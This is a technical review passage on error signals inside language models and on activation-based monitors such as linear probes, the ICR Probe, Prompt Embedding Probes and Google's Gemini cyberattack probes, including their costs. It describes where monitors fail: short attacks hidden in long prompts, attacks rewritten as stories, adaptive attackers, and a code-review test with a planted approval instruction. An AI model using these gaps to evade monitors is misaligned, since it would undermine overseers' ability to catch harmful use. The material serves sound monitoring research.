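The layer gets the same answer without computing the gradient. It multiplies each $x_i$ by the query first, so its intermediate values are 3 and 6, then 6 and 24. Neither the gradient −5 nor the weight 2 appears. Linear attention also has a recurrent form, which gives identical outputs but adds up the products $y_ix_i$ as the tokens arrive and stores the total, here 10. That total is the gradient times $-N$, so an observer could read the gradient from it.

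With several layers, even the ordinary form contains prediction errors that are useful to a monitor. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer also subtracts the current prediction from the label stored at each example. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer predicts 3 for the query and leaves errors of 1 and 2 at the two examples. The second layer uses these errors to raise the prediction to 4.5. They are activations, and they are the errors of a small linear model fitted to the examples. They don't show how far the transformer's own answer is from the truth.

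### Evidence from small transformers

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, and the two methods' predictions responded almost identically to changes in the query. After a correction for scale, the average of the trained and constructed weights worked as well as either set alone.

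The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way. A fixed step size suits only a certain range of inputs. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$, a step size of 0.4 gives $w=4$ and a prediction of 12 for the query 3, but the right answer is 6. When von Oswald and colleagues used inputs with a larger range than in training, the trained layer's loss rose along with gradient descent's. This is strong evidence that this layer performs gradient descent, because an exact least-squares calculation would still have given the right answer.

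The match was looser for more realistic models. Transformers with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, after the researchers tuned its settings to fit, which took ten additional parameters for five layers. Models with softmax attention also resembled the construction, but less closely. When inputs and labels came as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step, apparently because its first layer had to copy each label next to its input. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

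### Do trained language models do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results provide little evidence about language models. The small transformers were trained only on sequences of regression examples, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and develops the ability to use examples along the way.

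One objection is that the published construction needs matrices that are almost all zeros. At the width of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so dense matrices could perform the same computation. Shen and colleagues also point out that another model, GPT-J, kept its ability to learn from examples while its weights kept changing during training. This objection is also weak, since many different weights can compute the same function.

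Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. A gradient averaged over all the examples doesn't depend on their order, but a language model's answers do, as they confirmed by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. This rules out an exact match with averaged gradient descent, but not with a method that updates after each example, because that method's result can also depend on order. For example, with a step size of 0.4, it ends at $w=2.08$ after the conflicting examples $(1,2)$ and then $(1,4)$, and at $w=1.76$ in the reverse order.

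They also compared prompting with fine-tuning by gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently, and how they compared depended on the dataset, the model and the number of examples. This is good evidence against the idea that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning of the whole model or an obvious part of it. Some attention layers could still carry out gradient steps on a small model defined by the prompt.

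Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a more general equivalence. In a transformer, attention passes its output to an MLP. Suppose the MLP's first weight is 2, and attention's output for the query is 1 without the examples and 1.5 with them. The MLP then computes $2\times1.5=3$. It would have computed the same value without the examples if its weight had been 3. In general, if $A$ is attention's output without the examples and $\delta A$ is the change that the examples cause, the smallest equivalent change in the weight matrix is

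$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A^{\mathsf T}}{\|A\|^2}$$

Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never performs this update. The formula also holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so it can't show that a model has learned to learn.

They also write the series of updates, one for each additional token of context, as gradient descent. But they point out that any series of additive changes can be written this way. For example, a weight that goes from 0 to 5 and then to 3 has followed gradient descent with a step size of 1 on the losses $-5w$ and then $2w$. The claim is informative only if the loss matters for the task. Dherin and colleagues show that the loss can be the squared error on the examples if attention is linear and has suitable weights.

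A model's outputs alone often don't show which method it uses. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, exact least squares gives $w=10/5=2$ and predicts 6, the same as the gradient step. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) proposes that models learn different strategies under different training conditions, and finds that their behaviour matches Bayes-optimal predictions in three settings. The models might still be using gradient descent to approximate those predictions. A review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026), says it is still debated whether each layer performs one gradient step.

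Better evidence would come from inside a language model. If the construction is roughly right, the activations at each example should contain the error that remains after each layer, and changing that error should change the answer by the amount calculated from the next gradient step. Until someone finds this, there is no good reason for a monitor to treat any activation of a language model as a gradient.

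### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

There is more direct evidence about an error signal from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between this estimate and a better-informed one made a step later:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

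Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a player expected 5 points from a move. The move earns nothing immediately but leads to a position worth 8. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $0+7.2-5=2.2$, so the move turned out better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for that move rises from 5 to 6.1.

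Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B while the model played simple games described in the prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each of the model's 80 layers and searched for features that rise and fall with the TD error of a simulated learner.

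In one game, the model chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. It did better than chance, and a simulated learner that takes future rewards into account matched its choices better than one that considers only the immediate reward. The feature most correlated with the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse and less like the simulated learner, but zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make its choices less like the learner's.

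In another test, the model predicted the moves of agents learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted better when the prompt contained the real rewards instead of random ones, so it was using the rewards. Four features in different layers correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher, and removing them made the predictions clearly worse.

In the remaining test, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of 15 named points in three clusters and predicted the next point. A TD method can learn such a network by estimating how often each point will come up later. The best feature for this method's error had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a signal based on how unlikely each step was. Removing the feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The original accuracy was close to the maximum, because the walk has about four possible next points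 at every step.

These results are stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but they don't establish that the features act as errors. Demircan and colleagues picked the best match from all the features in many layers, which inflates the correlations, and a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. A feature for "the last reward was good" would also correlate with the TD error, and removing it would hurt performance too. In the grid test, errors that concern only the immediate reward also had high correlations. The feature with the lowest correlation is a weak control because it may rarely be active.

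Demircan and colleagues fixed the layer-34 feature at −10 and found that later layers tracked expected rewards less well. This type of autoencoder never produces negative feature values in normal operation, so the damage could come from putting the model in an unnatural state rather than from a wrong error signal. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders were specific to each task, that they tested only one model, and that they don't know which components compute the signal.

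### Value and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals while models solved mathematics problems. Here the value of a partly written solution is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from that point. They trained a small network to predict this value from the activations of one layer, then kept only the entries of the residual stream to which the network gave the most weight. Fewer than 1% of the entries, which they call value neurons, were enough to preserve the prediction's accuracy.

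They then set 1% of the entries in a single layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to zero. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over layers 2 to 5.

| Entries set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random entries | 74.6% |
| Entries chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Entries with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Entries chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |

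Removing value neurons from layer 2 also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons are specific to reward. However, general damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because a mathematics solution is long and one mistake can ruin it, while factual questions need only short answers.

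Xu and colleagues mention a more serious problem, which is that the chosen entries may overlap with those that have very large activations. Setting those entries to zero might disrupt a model regardless of what information they carry. The comparisons in the table don't rule this out. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and not conclusive, but in their conclusion they state that the interventions confirm a specific connection to reward.

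Value neurons predicted success before the model started writing with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe on the full activations scored 0.60, and question length alone scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than value neurons on both benchmarks. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the question's difficulty, as with Grad Detect. At the end of the answer, the AUROC for value neurons was mostly above 0.8.

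The "dopamine neurons" are meant to track changes in value, and are named after the dopamine cells in the brain that respond to unexpected rewards. Xu and colleagues sampled several continuations after each paragraph of a solution to estimate the chance of success, and used the change from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. Without discounting, a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 gives an error of 0.5. They trained another small network to predict these errors from the activations, using only changes larger than 0.3 for both training and testing. A small share of the activation entries was again enough to predict the errors.

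Using this signal to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. But this doesn't show that the model computes a TD error. The activations might contain the earlier and current values separately, and the two-layer probe could do the subtraction. The activations might also just show that the last paragraph contained an obvious mistake. The probe's correlation with the error doesn't apply to most ordinary steps, because the probe never had to handle small changes in value.

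### What would show that a model uses such a signal?

An experiment would first have to separate the TD error from the reward. If a player expects 10 points and gets 10, the error is 0, but if the player expects nothing and gets 10, the error is 10. A feature that tracks the error should respond differently in these two cases, while one that tracks the reward should respond the same way. In a second comparison, with different rewards but the same error, only the feature that tracks the reward should respond differently.

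The experimenter could then change the feature just after an outcome, within its normal range, and look at later choices. In the earlier example, an error of 2.2 raised the estimate for one move from 5 to 6.1. Setting the error to zero should leave that estimate at 5, and doubling it should raise the estimate to 7.2, while the estimates for unrelated moves stay the same. The existing studies report a general loss of performance after removing a feature, which is much weaker evidence because many kinds of damage would cause the same loss.

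Even a feature that passed these tests would not be the gradient that trained the weights. Llama 3 70B learned to predict text, and each of its weights received a gradient from the next-token loss. The TD error in its activations is a single number about a game in the current prompt, and it doesn't change the weights. The Qwen model did go through reinforcement learning, but its training rewards depended on whether its answers were correct, and an activation can at most estimate that. The estimate could be wrong in the cases where a monitor is most needed.

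A reward error is also only one factor of a gradient. If a network with weights $w$ computes $Q$, the standard TD update changes each weight in proportion to

$$\delta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}$$

With $\delta=2.2$, each weight changes in proportion to 2.2 times its derivative, which is 1.1 for a derivative of 0.5, −2.2 for a derivative of −1, and 0 for a derivative of 0. Reading the 2.2 from an activation doesn't reveal these derivatives, and getting them would still require a backward pass.

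## How well do monitors of activations alone work, and what do they cost?

A monitor can read activations during the ordinary forward pass, so it doesn't need a backward pass, a stand-in target or a candidate word. Drechsel and Herbold found that activations were better than gradients for detecting a known concept. Google already runs such monitors on its Gemini models. The main difficulty is making them work on inputs that differ from their training examples.

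### Linear probes and their labels

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the residual stream at a chosen layer, and a constant $b$. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, a common version computes

$$q=\sigma\Big(b+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\mathsf T}h_j\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score into an estimated probability $q$ that the text has the property of interest. If the average activation is $(2,0,1)$, the weights are $(1,-2,0.5)$ and $b=-1$, the score is 1.5 and $q$ is 0.82. The monitor raises an alarm when $q$ exceeds a threshold, which the developer chooses using separate examples. Some probes use the activation at a single position, such as the end of the answer, instead of the average.

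The developer trains the probe by running the model on labelled texts, saving the activations and adjusting $w$ and $b$ by gradient descent. For a text with label $\ell$ (1 or 0) and average activation $\bar h$, the gradient for $w$ is $(q-\ell)\,\bar h$, which is again a prediction error times an activation. Training doesn't change the model's weights, and running the finished probe takes only multiplication and addition.

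The labels determine what the probe learns to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used short prompts that cybersecurity experts had labelled as attacks or harmless requests. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) wanted to detect false answers, so they labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. For trivia they searched for matching text, which can label a correct answer as false if the model words it differently.

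Wrong labels distort evaluation as well as training. If the two classes are equally large and a random 10% of the labels in each are wrong, even a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90. Systematic errors are worse, because a probe can learn the labeller's mistakes and score higher by repeating them.

A probe may also detect a property that the model doesn't use, as the Jacobian lens did when it showed "Spanish" during tasks that didn't depend on the word. This matters less for a monitor than for an explanation, since an unused property can still predict an error. But a probe for false answers might instead have learned to recognise questions about obscure places, and it would then fail on questions where the errors have another cause. Changing the activation along $w$ and watching the output would show whether the direction affects the model, but not whether the probe will work on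 new inputs.

### Copying an expensive measure into a cheap one

Labels can also come from a measure that is too slow for everyday use, such as semantic entropy, which Kamat and colleagues compared with Grad Detect. Computing it requires sampling several answers to the same question. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes $-\sum_g c_g\log c_g$, where $c_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all of them name Paris and 0.61 if seven name Paris and three name Lyon.

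In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single forward pass. This method requires sampling multiple answers only while training the probe, and the training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested these probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four sets of questions. Their AUROC for detecting false answers was between 0.64 and 0.78. A small network that reads one layer and was trained on correctness labels did better in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. The comparison leaves out semantic entropy itself, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by predicting semantic entropy from activations instead of computing it from samples.

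The same procedure should work for gradient scores. A developer would compute, say, GradSafe's score for several thousand prompts and train a probe to predict it from activations. No one seems to have published such an experiment. A probe would be pointless for GradNorm, because the forward pass gives the exact score. To predict a score based on the gradients of earlier layers, the probe would have to approximate the effect of all the later layers, which a linear probe might not be able to do.

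### Detecting false answers

Zhang and colleagues proposed to look at how each layer changes the residual stream instead of what the stream contains. Their ICR Probe works as follows:

1. For each token and layer, subtract the residual stream before the layer from the residual stream after it. The difference is the layer's update.
2. Measure how far the update points in the direction of the vectors at the tokens that the layer attends to most, and turn these lengths into shares with a softmax.
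3. Compare the shares with the layer's attention to the same tokens, averaged over its attention heads. The measure of disagreement, called Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares that don't overlap at all.
4. Average over the tokens to get one number per layer, and pass these numbers to a small network trained on labelled answers.

With two tokens, attention of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and update shares of $(0.5, 0.5)$ give a disagreement of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that attention determined the update, and a high value as a sign that the MLP contributed knowledge stored in its weights. This doesn't follow from the formula, because an attention head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices before adding it to the stream, and the result can point in a completely different direction from the original vector. The disagreement would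 then be high even if the MLP had added nothing.

The score can be useful without that interpretation. The ICR Probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84, the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The network that reads a single layer did better in the other two, both on TriviaQA. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention values with equal shares, the AUROC on one model fell only from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80, so the direction of the updates provides most of the signal. On a dataset other than the one used for training, the ICR Probe's average AUROC fell by 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for the single-layer network and 11.7% for the semantic entropy probes.

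Prompt Embedding Probes keep the classifier linear but change its input activations. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few learned vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning, as if they were extra words. The probe then computes $\sigma(w^{\mathsf T}\tilde h)$, where $\tilde h$ is the resulting activation at the chosen position. Training adjusts $w$ and the inserted vectors together and leaves the model's weights fixed. With five vectors and a width of 4,096, there are about 25,000 trained parameters. The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary linear probe on the best layer, then for the new method.

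| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Medical exams (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

The improvement is statistically reliable in every case except the smallest model on medical exams. Part of it may come from a weak baseline. The ordinary probe gets worse on trivia and mathematics as the model grows, which could mean that it fits noise when it has more activations. Regularization is supposed to prevent this, but Mrykhin and Malykh used one fixed setting for its strength.

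In eight of the nine cases, the new method also performed better before the model wrote its answer than the linear probe did afterwards. As with Grad Detect, these early predictions may depend only on the question's difficulty.

Results are weakest on unfamiliar questions. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, using a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. The AUROC was 0.63 for trivia, 0.53 for medical exams and 0.52 for mathematics, compared with 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57 for the linear probe, so neither is usable on unfamiliar questions. This is a hard test because the three datasets differ in answer format as well as subject, but users of a deployed model will often switch between subjects and formats too.

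### Probes for Gemini

Google faces a similar change in inputs on a larger scale. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, consisting mostly of code. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes before, after or between the pieces of code.

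Averaging the token scores can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest score instead finds the attack but causes false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances to produce one high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens will trigger an alarm, but 59% of those with 900,000 tokens will.

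Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores:

- A moving average gives half its weight to the newest token, and the probe uses the highest value it reaches.
- An attention probe passes each activation through a small network and computes a weighted average of the token scores. A learned vector determines how much each token counts.
- A rolling attention probe computes this weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one.
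- AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced about 2,500 further designs.

The table shows error rates in percent. The "story" attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as part of a narrative.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | "Story" attacks missed | Weighted error |
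|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

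The rolling attention probe performs almost as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which costs 22 times as much to train. It had a lower weighted error than either linear probe in every resampled comparison. It does poorly on the "story" attacks, and no monitor in the table detects 90% of them. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

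The last column combines these errors with the results on five other kinds of prompt. The paper's formula gives a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. The printed totals match the individual error rates only if a missed attack also has a weight of 2. With the stated weights, the error would be 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.2% for the rolling attention probe, 8.5% for the moving average and 12.3% for the plain average, so the two linear probes would swap ranks. The paper also states that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but its results table lists an error of 2.5% for that variant and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

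Combining a probe with a language model works better than using either alone, at least on these data. The probe's score is used to classify a prompt when it is very high or very low, and the language model classifies the rest. When 8% of the prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that had a lower error than Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending it even fewer prompts. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

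### Features and decoders

All of these probes need labelled examples of the property. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, by computing

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e)$$

and reconstructing $h$ from $f$. Someone then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a name. A monitor can track a named feature or use many features as the input to a small classifier.

Each autoencoder feature is a linear probe with a cutoff at zero. Its direction comes from the reconstruction task instead of from labelled examples, which is convenient if a suitable feature exists. But the autoencoder may have no feature for the property, and a name based on a few dozen texts may describe the feature badly. A developer needs labelled examples to check for these problems, and could use the same examples to train an ordinary probe.

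Decoders give plain-language answers to questions about activations. In the LatentQA method, Pan and colleagues insert activations from the model under study into a copy of that model, which they train to answer questions such as what goal the original model is pursuing. They know the right answers during training because they wrote the instructions that produced the activations. The same decoder can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe.

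Because the decoder is a language model, it can also produce a plausible answer that has little to do with the activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent results that make this a serious concern. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models given only the text did as well as decoders on tests of factual recall, and Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found that access to activations did not improve predictions of behaviour.

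### Does a monitor need the original activations?

Oldfield and colleagues tested this with a monitor that can read every layer. They gave models online posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly, once with a hint from the user about the answer and once without it. The label is 1 if the hint changed the model's answer. After the conversation, a special token switches on small added weight matrices, and the monitor answers "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" Training adjusts only the token and these matrices.

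The researchers trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation. In the first, another model had paraphrased the post. The second quoted the exact text inside a single message. The third kept the text and format but added a system prompt (an opening instruction) that identified the conversation as a replay. All labels came from the original conversations. The table gives the AUROC, along with two baselines that need no training.

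| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own report, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Margin between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Quoted conversation | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

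The original activations outperformed the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014, and for one of the four models the confidence interval includes zero. Having the model process the same text again in a different context therefore gives the monitor almost all the information it needs. Mrykhin and Malykh similarly found that the largest Qwen model was usually the best detector, even for answers that another model had written, so a detector's ability to judge the answer mattered more than access to the activations that produced it.

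The paraphrased version did worse partly because paraphrasing can change the model's behaviour. In 13 to 17% of the test cases, the hint changed the answer for one wording but not for the other. All the predictors did worse on these cases, but the monitor trained on original activations had the highest average AUROC, and its lead was often larger than on the other cases. So the original computation may be most useful where small details decide what the model does.

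The margin in the table is the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers, and anyone who can see the output probabilities can compute it. A model that only narrowly chose the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. The margin scores within about 0.01 to 0.05 of the best monitor in the table, but it was less dependable in a second task, in which the models reviewed code containing a planted instruction to approve it. The margin's AUROC in that task was 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.94 for the monitor, and 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B, slightly above the monitor's 0.80.

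Both tasks use single-word answers and no written reasoning. The results leave open whether original activations would help more when the task involves a long plan or the model conceals its aims.

The models' own reports are their answers to the same question about the same conversation, without the added weights. For the code reviews, these reports had an AUROC of 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.57 for Gemma-4-12B, about the level of guessing. Training raised Qwen3-14B's AUROC to 0.94, so the information was available to the model even though its untrained answers didn't reflect it.

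Oldfield and colleagues also checked that a trained report can depend on activations alone. They added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's residual stream in some runs and subtracted it in others, with nothing in the text to indicate which. Trained monitors could distinguish the two cases. An accurate report about ordinary behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model can also produce it by using the conversation to predict what a model would probably do.

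### What the monitors cost

A model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries needs about $1.6\times10^{10}$ operations per token for a forward pass, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two, one for the activation gradients and one for the parameter gradients. It therefore takes about $3.2\times10^{10}$ operations per token, or half that if the observer wants only activation gradients. A linear probe at one layer takes 8,192 operations per token, about one two-millionth of the forward pass.

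The next table gives the additional operations for a text of 1,000 tokens, leaving out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers.

| Addition to the forward pass | Operations | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | $8.2\times10^{6}$ | 0.00005% |
| Linear probes at all 32 layers | $2.6\times10^{8}$ | 0.002% |
| Follow-up question of 20 tokens, using stored keys and values | $3.2\times10^{11}$ | 2% |
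| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features at one layer | $5.4\times10^{11}$ | 3% |
| Second forward pass | $1.6\times10^{13}$ | 100% |
| Full backward pass | $3.2\times10^{13}$ | 200% |

Prompt Embedding Probes usually belong in the second-to-last row. They insert vectors at the beginning of the text, which changes the activations at every later token, so the monitor has to process the text separately to avoid affecting the model's answer. A gradient monitor may need the computation in both of the last two rows, because text-generation software normally discards the activations that a backward pass requires.

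Reading activations also takes much less memory than computing gradients. At two bytes per number, one layer's residual stream takes up 8 KB per token, and all 32 layers take up 262 KB. A probe that keeps a running total doesn't need to store even that much. For a typical design of this size, a full backward pass needs roughly 4 to 5 MB of stored values per token, or 4 to 5 GB for 1,000 tokens, unless the program saves memory by recomputing some of them. A complete set of parameter gradients adds 16 GB.

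In practice, getting the activations out of the serving software can take far more time than the probe's arithmetic. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of copying values from seven places in every layer to the computer's main memory, for models with 4 to 14 billion weights. PyTorch's built-in hooks, which call a separate function whenever a layer runs, added 34 to 60%, and NNsight, a library for examining models, added 54 to 71%. Both interrupt the prepared sequence of operations that lets the processor run fast, and both make the model wait for the copying.

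Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, first copies the values to a reserved area of the processor's memory, then moves them out while the model continues running. In the same test, it added 0.4 to 6.8% overhead. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights served users at a moderate rate and DMI-Lib exported the residual stream of every layer, the time per generated token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. A single probe could add even less overhead, since it can run on the same processor as the model and export only its score.

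Exporting too much data removes the advantage. With 325 reading points, including the attention values, the connection to main memory was too slow, and the overhead rose to 575–726%. Skipping some users' requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test, but left those requests unmonitored.

Which values a monitor reads also matters. Fast attention programs never store the complete attention values, so an ICR Probe would require changes to the serving software. In a test on a small Qwen model, reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, but reading attention's queries and keys changed it slightly at the usual numerical precision, because the program could no longer merge certain steps.
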